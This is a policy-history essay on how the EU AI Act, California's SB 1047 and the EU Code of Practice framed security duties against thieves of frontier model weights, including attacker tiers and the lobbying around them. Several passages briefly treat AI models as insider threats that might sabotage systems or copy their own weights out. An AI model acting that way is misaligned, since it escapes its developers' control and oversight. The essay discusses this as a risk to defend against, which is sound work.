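EU product laws often state a broad requirement and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. Once a body has written a standard and the Commission has accepted it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets the requirement.

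The AI Act applies this approach to general-purpose models, with an extra step because no standards for them existed. Article 55(2), as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. Developers that do not follow an approved code must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. The AI Office, a new body within the Commission, organises the drafting of the code and may invite developers and national authorities to take part, with support from civil society groups. If the code is late or inadequate, the Commission can write the rules itself.

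The December 6 draft said that codes should cover all of developers' duties, including cybersecurity. It gave specific instructions on some subjects, such as identifying systemic risks, but none on security. The code could therefore describe an attacker, as it did in 2025.

The Commission had explained this approach in the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal. Standards, other specifications or a developer's own engineering would supply the precise technical solutions for high-risk systems. The Commission called this flexibility "particularly important" because it let developers take account of scientific and technological progress. This is the closest thing in the Act's history to a stated reason for general wording on cybersecurity, and it supports the technology-neutral explanation. But the Commission wrote it more than two years before the Presidency's November note, and was defending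 flexibility about technical solutions. A duty that specified the attacker would also have allowed that flexibility.

The Presidency gave similar reasons for other provisions in late 2023. In October it wanted the Commission to be able to update the computing threshold so that the system "remains futureproof". It also recommended "technology neutral" wording for the duty to make AI-generated content detectable, because there was no established technical solution for text. In November it argued that regulating general-purpose models as a category made the whole approach technology-neutral. It did not apply this reasoning to the security clause.

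The drafters wrote the 10^25 threshold into the Act and gave the Commission power to amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. They could have done the same with a description of an attacker, so fear of obsolescence cannot fully explain why they did not. A drafter might reply that the threshold had to be in the Act because it determines which companies have duties at all, whereas a code could define "adequate" later. That distinction is reasonable, but nobody makes it in the negotiating papers.

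Leaving the details for later risks delay. In a 2026 text amending the Act, the Council of the EU acknowledged that late standards for high-risk systems had contributed to a heavier compliance burden than expected. The code of practice reduced this risk for general-purpose models because it did not depend on the standards bodies.

### What France, Germany, Italy and the companies opposed

The strongest resistance to binding rules for models came from Italy, France and Germany. On November 18, 2023, they circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, which opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits, but would initially face no sanctions for breaking the codes. The law firm Taylor Wessing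 attributed the governments' position to pressure from their domestic AI companies.

The proposal would have removed a binding security duty along with the other duties on these models, but the three governments did not object to covering security. They wrote that the codes would ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse" and that model cards must address "some level of transparency and security". "Abuse" may refer to users who misuse a model, so the governments may not have been thinking about theft.

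Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct, but only alongside binding obligations. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they wanted these for models with systemic risk, particularly on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. The final Act includes binding obligations in all these areas, so the three governments failed to remove the security duty.

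Their resistance may have made the rules less detailed. Taylor Wessing judged that the Commission's compromise weakened regulation overall, and the Presidency said its own November text contained "only very limited obligations". But Parliament's June text had not specified an attacker either, so this weakening cannot explain why the rules don't specify one.

Companies had lobbied on Parliament's article before the three governments intervened. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) went through the article point by point. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove predictability, interpretability and the involvement of independent experts from the paragraph that contained the cybersecurity requirement, arguing that the first two depended heavily on the companies that build applications. The main text of the paper did not ask them to remove the cybersecurity requirement.

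Microsoft did ask for an exemption from the whole paragraph for models that developers do not place on the market, presenting this as a way to protect open-source development. Meta (2023) wanted the article to apply only to closed models, with a separate article for open ones. A duty to prevent theft has little purpose if anyone can download the weights, so these requests are not evidence that the companies opposed security for closed models. But Microsoft's wording might also have exempted models that a company used only internally, whose weights could still be worth stealing.

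Trade associations appealed to technology neutrality to oppose special rules for foundation models, while the Presidency used the same term to defend such rules. Polish Confederation Lewiatan's *EU AI Act* (2023) asked negotiators to preserve the Commission's "technology-neutral, risk-based approach" to these models, and DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) argued that the proposed rules did not follow the same principle. The associations' appeals to neutrality therefore do not show that anyone considered describing an attacker and decided against it.

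The published record gives little support to the lobbying explanation in the EU. Companies may have made other requests in private, but the main drafts contained no wording about attackers for them to oppose. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reported in January 2024 that, even after the December deal, France was considering assembling enough votes to block the Act and win concessions on foundation models. The governments' ambassadors approved the agreement on February 2, with the security clause intact.

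### The EU's limited powers over national security

The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. This might have discouraged negotiators from writing about hostile intelligence services.

The negotiators did disagree about national security, but their dispute was over which government uses of AI the Act would cover and had no direct connection with the attackers that companies must stop. The governments wanted the Act to exempt their own national security activities, and Parliament would not accept the Council's wording. In the Council of the EU's note of November 24, the Presidency proposed separating the member states' powers over security from the exclusion of military and defence activities.

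The limit on the EU's powers may have influenced the definition of systemic risk. The Presidency's version of November 28 included "risks to national security", but by December 6 this had become negative effects on "public security", a term that the EU treaties also use when they allow governments to restrict trade. The leaked draft does not explain the change. If concern about the limit was the reason, negotiators were choosing security terms carefully while they settled the duties on developers. Both versions of the definition cover harm that a model might cause, and neither mentions people who might steal the model.

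The treaties allow the EU to discuss hostile states. In 2019 the member states, supported by the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a risk assessment of 5G mobile networks that identified states and state-backed groups as the most serious threat. An assessment is easier to agree on than a law because it imposes no duties. But a law that requires companies to protect the products they sell in Europe regulates the market, even if the expected thief works for a foreign government. The EU's limited powers could explain why the Act avoids some phrases, but they hardly explain why it does not describe an attacker by skill and budget.

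### No proposal for attacker tiers

None of the security clauses in these drafts ranks attackers by capability, and neither the three governments nor Microsoft suggested in their papers that one should. A Presidency proposal of early November came closest, calling for "red teams" to test the most capable models. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* described these as groups that "pretend to be a threat actor", but that explanation is the law firm's own and does not specify how capable the imagined attacker should be.

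Timing may be part of the reason. RAND published its full report on model weights in 2024, after the political agreement, so the negotiators did not have the finished scale to copy. In October, the Presidency wrote that knowledge of the systemic risks from very capable models was "still evolving", and proposed a forum where developers could discuss best practices. In November, it proposed an observer's seat for the EU's cybersecurity agency on the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. These plans suggest that the drafters expected to need outside expertise, which is equally consistent with their lacking it themselves and with deliberate delegation.

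There is even less evidence that secrecy explains why the Act does not specify attackers. The Council's notes are marked "LIMITE", which restricts their circulation but is not a security classification. In the passages on general-purpose models, the Presidency does not mention classified threats or suggest that it had to withhold details about attackers.

The notes contain proposals and questions for governments, but not the discussions that followed. Between October 24 and November 24 alone, the Council's negotiators held six technical meetings with Parliament, had "numerous informal contacts" and collected written answers from the member states. If a government raised the threat from foreign intelligence services in one of those exchanges, the notes do not record it.

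## California's SB 1047 names sophisticated attackers and is vetoed, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate developers of AI models larger than any that then existed. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Every version discussed here, including the first and the last, would have required developers to consider a particular class of attacker when securing their models. None of the main drafts of the EU's AI Act had included such a requirement.

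### The definition and where it came from

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These would have had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks "from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

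The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as "an adversary with sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". Such an attacker combines several methods, such as hacking, physical entry and deception. It typically aims to establish and extend its presence in an organisation's computer systems so that it can steal information, disrupt an important activity, or be ready to disrupt one later.

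Almost all of this language matches a definition in NIST's glossary of security terms. Both definitions include the same expertise and resources, the same three examples of methods and the same aims. But the bill leaves out NIST's requirements that the attacker pursue its aims repeatedly over a long period, adapt to the defender's efforts and be determined to keep going, which are what make the threat "persistent". California's definition is therefore slightly broader, because a well-funded group that tried once and gave up would still qualify.

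The wording matches NIST's too closely to be a coincidence, and the drafters relied on NIST elsewhere in the bill. Copying is one possible reason AI laws use general wording, but it can also put an attacker into a law, depending on what the drafter copies. The borrowing also weakens the explanation that legislators leave attackers out because they lack expertise, since a drafter needs little technical knowledge to reuse a published definition.

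The definition covers foreign intelligence services without mentioning countries or governments. It would also cover a criminal group with enough skill and money. This wording let Wiener's drafters avoid the diplomatic difficulty of naming hostile states, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had in 1967.

### A class of attacker without a tier

The bill sets no threshold for "sophisticated" or "significant." Of the attackers on RAND's scale, the definition clearly excludes an amateur with $1,000 and clearly includes a state that assigns 1,000 people to an operation. Ten experienced criminals with $1 million are harder to place, because they may not have "significant" resources but are probably covered by the undefined phrase "other sophisticated actors." The bill would have required developers to consider capable attackers, but it did not specify whether to plan for ten of them or a thousand.

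The bill would have required developers to adopt protections appropriate to the risks, including those from advanced persistent threats, but it did not say the protections had to defeat such attackers. Suppose a developer concluded that a foreign intelligence service might try to steal its model weights, judged this unlikely, and chose defences that would stop a criminal syndicate but not the service. It could argue that those defences were appropriate to the risk it had found. It could make this argument only if it had considered foreign services, because the bill required it to do so.

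The clause was therefore more specific about attackers than California's older requirement that state agencies guard against "anticipated threats", but much less specific than the design basis threat for nuclear sites.

The reference to risk could also have raised the standard. The bill covered mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes committed by an AI model, and other harms of similar gravity. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the risk of losing its weights would be grave even if theft were unlikely, and a court might have expected security to match that risk. The same sentence could require modest security for one model and extraordinary security for another. That flexibility is the usual argument for a general standard, and SB 1047 kept it while still mentioning sophisticated attackers.

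### How the security clause changed

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, already contained the final definition of attackers. Its security clause also listed theft, misappropriation, malicious use, and inadvertent release or escape as dangers to model weights. After six rounds of amendments, the security clause in the June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was identical.

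The first substantial rewrite came on June 18, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill. Its staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), includes the committee's proposed text.

| | Introduced, February 7 | Committee text, June 18 | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for protections | "Appropriate" to the risks | "Appropriate" to the risks | "Reasonable", and "appropriate" to the risks |
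| Attackers | Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors | The same | The same |
| Theft of weights | Listed in the clause | Not listed | Not listed |
| Models protected | Covered models that the developer could not show to be safe | All covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | The same |
| State guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it |

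The June rewrite strengthened the security duty in one respect. Until then, a developer could avoid the duty by determining before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a developer could hardly test a model that did not yet exist. The committee's staff also objected that exempting some very large models made little sense when the bill was based on the assumption that such models were risky. The committee removed the exemption, so the security duty applied to every covered model.

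The staff did not explain why the committee removed the list of dangers to weights. The deletion probably changed little for theft, since a thief who copies the weights has gained unauthorised access. Developers would still have had to report any theft of weights within 72 hours. The remaining wording covered accidental release by an employee less clearly.

The word "reasonable" entered the clause after the June hearing, most likely by the mid-August changes. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a page on a bill-tracking service, lists an amendment on July 3, and Wiener announced a larger set of changes on August 15. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, described a further amendment in late August, but it appeared to affect only the membership of a new state board.

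It is less clear who asked for the word "reasonable" in the security clause. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the mid-August changes in detail in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that Wiener had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. He explained that developers could not foresee every harm because models sometimes behave unexpectedly, and that "reasonable care" was the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The same reasoning might explain "reasonable" in the security clause, but Calvin did not mention that clause. That omission slightly favours the July amendment as the word's source, although he may have thought the word too minor to list.

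Another possibility is that a drafter added "reasonable" to the AI bill for consistency, because it had been California's usual word for data security since 2004. In June Wiener had promised the Assembly committee to bring the bill's terminology into line with industry standards "without affecting the overall impact of the bill". This explanation fits his promise, but nobody is on record giving it as the reason.

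The addition is a little surprising, because legislative staff had already complained about the word. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) said that reasonableness was common in tort law but appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that it could make the bill hard to interpret.

### The power to add detail

The February version of the bill included a way to settle which attackers a developer must withstand. It would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology and required it to issue guidance, standards and best practices, including "more specific requirements" on developers' duties. Developers would have had to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the division and NIST, industry best practices and the work of standards bodies. The division could have announced that a model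 with certain capabilities needed protection against a large state, and developers would have had to provide it. American nuclear law works in much the same way, with a regulator specifying the threat and operators protecting against it.

Wiener left this guidance open on purpose. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, he argued that the field would keep adapting, so nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines or even the organisations that would write them. This is the reasoning behind technology-neutral drafting, given by the bill's author while the legislature was considering the text. But he was defending the general reference to guidance, and he did not say that an attacker tier would go out of date. His bill also described an attacker.

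The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that developers could not know what would count as "industry best practices" or which standards bodies mattered. The June rewrite then replaced the duty to implement guidance with a duty to consider it. The committee also deleted a provision that let the division add criteria for developers' safety protocols, the documents describing how they managed risks. The timing fits the lobbying explanation. However, the Senate staff had independently called the language "arguably overly vague", and in the same rewrite the Assembly committee gave the division new powers over computing thresholds and the accreditation of auditors. A committee that only wanted to satisfy industry would probably not have added those powers.

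In August Wiener removed the division from the bill. Calvin attributed the change to people who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency, an existing department, would instead have had to issue guidance by January 2027 and every year afterwards. The guidance could have included more specific requirements under developers' duties. It would have had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and be approved by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that included one expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

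The bill required developers only to consider the agency's guidance. The California Legislature gave the agency binding powers over the computing thresholds and the rules for annual independent audits, and it could have done the same for security but did not. An attacker tier in the guidance might still have had some effect, because a court or auditor assessing whether a developer's protections were reasonable would probably have consulted it.

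Developers could also have specified attackers themselves. Their safety protocols would have been a natural place to say which attackers their defences could stop, although the bill did not require this. Each protocol had to describe in detail how the company would meet its obligations, and state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to check them. The company would then have published a redacted version.

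### What staff, sponsors and the author said about attackers

Legislators who relied on the staff summaries would not have known that the security clause mentioned attackers. In their April analysis, the Senate staff first described the clause as requiring protections "appropriate given the associated risks", and later added its list of dangers to model weights. Both times they left out the reference to advanced persistent threats that came next. The Assembly staff's June summary omitted it too, although they reprinted the full text at the end. They explained many of the committee's amendments at length but never discussed why the attacker wording was there or why it should stay.

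The sponsors said little more about attackers in the statements that the two committees reproduced. Encode Justice told the Senate committee that developers needed tight security "to block hackers and prevent misuse", without distinguishing amateurs from intelligence services. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote that without the bill "the nation's security could be seriously harmed", but the quoted passage does not mention theft.

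Wiener said that one part of the bill would help prevent the misuse of AI by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". He was explaining why cloud companies should identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model, so he was concerned there about adversaries building a dangerous model rather than stealing one. Still, the remark counts against the idea that diplomatic caution kept him from mentioning hostile states.

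General ignorance of technology does not explain the staff's silence well. In June, the Assembly staff questioned the bill's threshold for deciding when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. To show how little extra training can change a model, they compared the 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 that OpenAI suggested could begin to alter a model's behaviour. Staff who could do this could have understood a table of attacker tiers, although they may not have known that one existed. They did not cite RAND's full report, which had appeared only weeks earlier.

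In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights. The Senate staff quoted this promise to show that developers had already accepted duties like those in the bill. The promise includes insider threats, which SB 1047's security clause does not mention, but the staff did not compare the two or suggest adding insiders.

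They did want the bill to be more precise in general. They wrote that it needed "concrete benchmarks and standards" to give developers clear direction and let prosecutors hold them to it. They also suggested independent audits, which the legislature adopted, but the guidance that might have supplied the benchmarks became advisory two months later.

### What the companies objected to

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the bill contained "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements". The coalition's arguments were more mixed than this quotation suggests, and did not simply call for replacing general wording with more specific duties.

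Some of the coalition's objections concerned uncertainty. It said that developers could not tell which models the bill covered, especially under an early test that compared a model's performance with other models'. It also could not tell what "industry best practices" would include. It proposed that California wait for the US AI Safety Institute to finish its work, after which the state could consider security protocols tied to the federal standards. On its face, the coalition was asking for precise requirements later. But its proposal would also have postponed any requirement, and it did not promise to support the standards once they existed.

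Other arguments were for looser duties, and more exact wording would not have answered them. The coalition opposed penalties for developers who failed to foresee and block harmful uses of their models by other people, because it thought responsibility should rest with the user who intended the harm. It also opposed the duty to be able to shut a model down, because this might discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", and called some of the dangers imaginary.

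In April the coalition warned against a patchwork of state laws "that go into as much detail as SB 1047". The same opponents found the bill too vague in places and too detailed overall, which suggests that vagueness was not their main concern. The committees quoted none of them objecting to the words "advanced persistent threats" or asking for a clearer description of the attacker.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered in a July 2024 letter to Wiener to support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the state to focus on deterring catastrophes instead of prescribing safety practices in advance, and to let companies decide what their safety protocols contained. A court would then consider the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The final bill included protocol quality as a factor in that decision.

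The final text of SB 1047 still let the attorney general sue developers that broke the law and ask a court for an injunction, although TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had persuaded the state to remove the language allowing such suits. Wiener gave up the power to fine developers for violations that had caused no harm and posed no imminent threat. Weak security alone would therefore seldom have led to a fine until someone had exploited it or was about to.

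This concession probably affected model security more than any change to the security clause. Under the August text, a court would usually have decided what security was reasonable only after a theft, too late to guide the developer.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener in August. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that a state law might slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill. OpenAI's argument resembles the one the Atomic Energy Commission accepted for nuclear plants, since both treat foreign threats as the national government's responsibility. But OpenAI used it to oppose the whole bill and did not ask for an exemption from defending against foreign states.

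Companies therefore influenced who would enforce SB 1047, when they could be fined and how much force official guidance would have, but the attacker wording stayed in the bill. They may not have minded it, or it may have burdened them little because the duty was already flexible and the August changes had made fines less likely. A company that expected to argue later over what was "appropriate" had no urgent reason to oppose a definition beforehand. Neither explanation supports the claim that industry pressure removed attacker descriptions from this bill.

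### Whether any company could stop such attackers

A developer could fairly have objected that the clause required the impossible. It called for protections "to prevent" unauthorised access and mentioned the attackers that are hardest to keep out. If the clause meant that developers had to keep out even the most capable states, which RAND considered impossible in 2024, every developer would have broken the law from the first day of training, and the attorney general could have chosen whom to pursue. The Chamber's phrase "technically infeasible" comes closest to this objection in the committee analyses, but the coalition applied it to the bill's requirements generally.

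The penalties made the objection more serious. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have let the state fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the fine could have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, in addition to damages.

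The clause required protections that were appropriate and, in the final text, reasonable, but it did not require them to succeed. Under negligence law, someone who takes reasonable care is not liable merely because harm occurs. Calvin described reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A developer that had isolated its weights, screened its staff and tested its defences could therefore lose the weights to an intelligence service without breaking the law.

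This gives the added word "reasonable" some practical importance. "Appropriate in light of the risks" refers only to the danger, not to what a company can achieve. A strict judge might have decided that only near-perfect security was appropriate for a model that could help cause mass casualties if stolen. "Reasonable" allows the judge to consider cost and feasibility as well. The difference matters a great deal for the sophisticated attackers the clause mentioned, but hardly at all for ordinary criminals, whom a competent company can usually keep out.

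The final bill also listed considerations for judging reasonable care, none of them conclusive. One was whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models. A court might have debated whether the list applied to the security clause, which used the phrase "reasonable ... protections" and not "reasonable care". If it did, a developer could have defended itself by showing that its rivals were no better prepared. That seems fair to the individual company, but if every developer had prepared only for criminals, the comparison would have made such limited preparation look acceptable. RAND saw this danger in letting organisations set their own requirements.

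The reply answers the objection that the duty is impossible to meet, but it makes the duty less clear. If a company need only be reasonable, the mention of advanced persistent threats no longer establishes how much protection it needs. The mention is still useful because it identifies attackers the company should consider and gives a prosecutor an argument against one that ignored foreign intelligence services. A developer whose security plan assumed only amateur attackers would have had great difficulty calling it reasonable under SB 1047, whereas under a bare duty of "reasonable security" it could at least have tried.

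Nuclear law excuses plant operators from defending against enemy states. SB 1047 gave developers no such exemption, but it also did not require them to defeat any particular attacker. The nuclear approach gives companies more certainty, but it works for the public only if the government takes responsibility for the attackers that companies may ignore. SB 1047 did not arrange for federal or state authorities to defend developers' networks.

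### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the bill's selection of models by training cost and computing power. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that regulation had to be adaptable and based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

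None of Newsom's reasons for the veto concerned the protection of model weights. He did not mention advanced persistent threats, theft or the wording of the security duty, and his best-known phrase, "a false sense of security", referred to public reassurance. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted the need for safety protocols.

One of Governor Newsom's criticisms might have applied indirectly to the security clause. He objected that the bill applied stringent standards even to basic uses of a large model, and those standards included the duty to guard against sophisticated attackers. His proposed alternative, regulating systems according to how and where they are used, also fits security poorly, because a thief who copies the weights can use the model for any purpose, whatever its developer intended. But he did not connect these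 points to security. A drafter who wanted to meet his objections would have had to change which models the bill covered, but could have left the description of the attacker as it was.

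## The EU Code of Practice specifies attackers, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act left it to a code of practice to explain what "adequate" cybersecurity protection means. Outside experts wrote that code between October 2024 and July 2025. In two of their three public drafts, they set a minimum level of attacker that developers of the most capable models would have to withstand. Neither the EU's negotiators nor California's legislature had set one. The experts removed this minimum from the final text, which has each developer specify its own attackers.

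The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the chapter on safety and security. Around 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers, civil society groups and representatives of member states, could comment on the drafts. Developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. Signing the Code is voluntary.

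### Three drafts and a final text

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) did not describe any outside attacker. Developers that signed the Code would have had to explain how they protected unreleased model weights and the information needed to train or use the models. Their measures would have had to be proportional to the risk, and could have included access controls, regular attempts by testers to break in, and "screening for insider threats".

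The chairs left open whether to describe attackers. They wrote that they had lacked time to make detailed proposals, and they asked respondents which cybersecurity standards should apply to these models. Congressional drafters also blame a lack of time, but the chairs expected to return to the subject within weeks.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on December 19, 2024, committed signatories to thwarting theft of their model weights by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats", in line with RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). The commitment also covered secrets such as unreleased algorithmic insights. The draft encouraged developers to work towards SL4 or above if they expected "state-level adversaries" to try to steal their weights.

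The chairs said they had named a level because respondents had asked for more concrete measures. They chose one they believed was appropriate and expected feedback on it. They did not identify the respondents who had asked. Drafters of these laws rarely gave a reason for particular wording at the time they wrote it.

The chairs specified an attacker in the same draft even though they were worried about obsolescence. In the part on safety measures, which limit what a model will do for its users, they declined to require a fixed set because it might become outdated or "actively counterproductive". In the part on security, however, they specified a long list of techniques as well as the attacker, including encryption with at least 256-bit security.

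The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, kept SL3 as a minimum but let developers meet an "equivalent" goal instead. The chairs now counted AI systems among the possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. They also replaced the encouragement to go beyond SL3 with a commitment to achieve higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, on terms set by the Code's detailed measures.

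In the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues replaced the minimum with a duty to define a "Security Goal".

| | Attackers described | Outside benchmark | Who chooses the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Insiders only, as a possible subject of screening | None; the chairs asked which standards should apply | Nobody has to; the developer describes its security measures |
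| December 2024 | "Highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders | SL3; SL4 or above encouraged against states | The Code sets the minimum; the developer judges whether to expect states |
| March 2025 | "Well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders | At least SL3 "or equivalent"; SL4 and SL5 as examples of higher goals | The Code sets the minimum, and its measures govern the higher goals |
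| July 2025 | "Non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" | None required; RAND's report is an example of relevant guidance | The developer, within those three categories |

The July text is more specific about attackers than the AI Act, because it requires signatories to specify them. But it describes only the kind of attacker, while the December and March drafts also described the attacker's strength. The July text therefore puts a lone amateur and a criminal syndicate with $1 million in the same category, "non-state external threats".

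### What a signatory must decide

Measure 6.1 of the final text requires developers to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers their security is intended to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. An appendix explains that insider threats can come from the models themselves, through sabotage or by copying their own weights out.

The developer must then add any other attackers it expects. These can include states, although the measure does not mention them. If a developer expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model, it must include that service in the goal. This is stricter than the position in December, when the chairs only encouraged developers to prepare for the states they expected. It is also easier to avoid, because a developer that does not expect a state attack has no duty to plan for one, and no minimum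 level applies until it does. This gives developers some reason to keep their expectations low.

The developer has to consider the current and expected capabilities of its models when it defines the goal. A model that could help build a biological weapon is worth more to a thief than a model that writes advertising copy, and it may attract more capable thieves. The Code has no table matching capabilities to attackers, so the developer has to match them itself.

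Measure 6.2 requires security that is "appropriate" to meet the goal. The Code was meant to explain that word, and here its meaning is clearer because an outsider can ask whether the measures would stop the attackers specified in the goal. The developer may introduce its measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. It must also achieve the objectives in Appendix 4, whatever attackers it has chosen. The appendix suggests methods for each objective, such as a register of every device that stores weights, background checks on staff who can reach them, and frequent simulated attacks, but a developer may use another method that achieves the same objective.

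Appendix 4 limits how far a developer could exploit the lack of a required level. A company whose security goal covered only amateur attackers would still have to check its staff and encrypt its weights. Commitment 6, which sets these requirements, also requires enough protection to keep the risks from theft "acceptable". Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them.

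Before putting the model on the market, the developer reports the goal to the AI Office and explains how its security meets that goal. The explanation must cover how far the developer's measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code names RAND's report as an example of such guidance. The AI Office receives the whole document except what national security law requires the developer to remove.

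The Code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. The chapter does not give a reason, but a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

### An example of a Security Goal

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code with the public 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company without such a framework could start from the template in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR wrote the template from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, and warned that it might not fully follow the Code and that its security measures might not be sufficient.

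Suppose a developer expects its next model to help non-experts with biological weapons so much that an attack killing more than 100 people becomes significantly more likely to succeed. METR's template has a risk tier for such models and requires SL3 before the company develops one. METR pointed out that the Code does not prescribe this choice, but the developer could still adopt it and plan for RAND's OC3 attacker when defending against outsiders.

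The developer would list as insiders the model itself and the employees and contractors who can access the weights. It would also decide whether the model could find and exploit a weakness in the company's systems.

In one of METR's optional risk scenarios, "a top state cyberattacker" steals a model and uses it to accelerate AI research. For models that could speed up that research, the template requires SL3 "or higher". A developer that copied the scenario and chose SL3 would have described an attacker that SL3 is not meant to stop. The developer could say that it considers the theft possible but does not expect it. If it does expect the theft, its Security Goal has to include the state attacker.

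The developer might state its security goal in two sentences. Its security is intended to stop criminal groups of up to ten experienced people with $1 million, as well as staff, contractors or models that misuse their access. By the time a model reaches the next risk tier, the developer's security should also stop a standard operation by a leading intelligence service, which corresponds to RAND's OC4. The developer would then choose its security measures, check them against Appendix 4, have testers attack its systems, and report the results to the AI Office.

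A competitor with an equally capable model could write only the first of those sentences and also claim to comply. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that company had good grounds for not expecting a state attack. That judgment requires knowledge of attackers and of the newest models, and the chairs doubted that the office had enough staff. Their statement on the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI developments.

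METR's template reflects what changed in the Code between March and July. In the summary of what appears to be an earlier version, based on the March draft, METR included security "meeting at least RAND SL3". In the August summary, METR instead calls for measures designed to protect against "threat actors", and SL3 appears only further down, as METR's suggestion for particular risk tiers.

### Why SL3 disappeared

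In that statement, the chairs did not explain the change. They wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had dealt with "challenging legal constraints", but did not connect either remark to security or RAND.

Industry pressure is a plausible cause. The first draft that included SL3 was open for comment until January 2025 and the second until the end of March, and developers could also object in their workshops. They had a motive, since a fixed minimum costs more than one they set themselves, and the order of events is consistent with lobbying.

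The evidence does not include an objection to SL3 from a named company. The chairs reported receiving 354 responses to the November draft and 336 to the December draft, but these counts do not show who asked for what. The final text also kept many expensive measures, including background checks, independent security reviews and periodic tests of employees' integrity. If developers persuaded the chairs to drop SL3 to save money, they did not persuade them to drop these. Companies may have cared more about avoiding a fixed level than about the individual measures, especially as they can substitute alternatives for many of them. Developers' written comments on the March draft would be the best evidence on this question.

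Doubts about RAND's scale could also explain the change, since RAND had not offered it as a compliance regime. The chairs relied on it less with each version. In December SL3 was a "benchmark", in March it was a "security goal" that a developer could replace with an equivalent, and by July RAND's report was an example in brackets. This looks like growing caution about using a research report as a legal test, but gradual concessions to companies would look the same.

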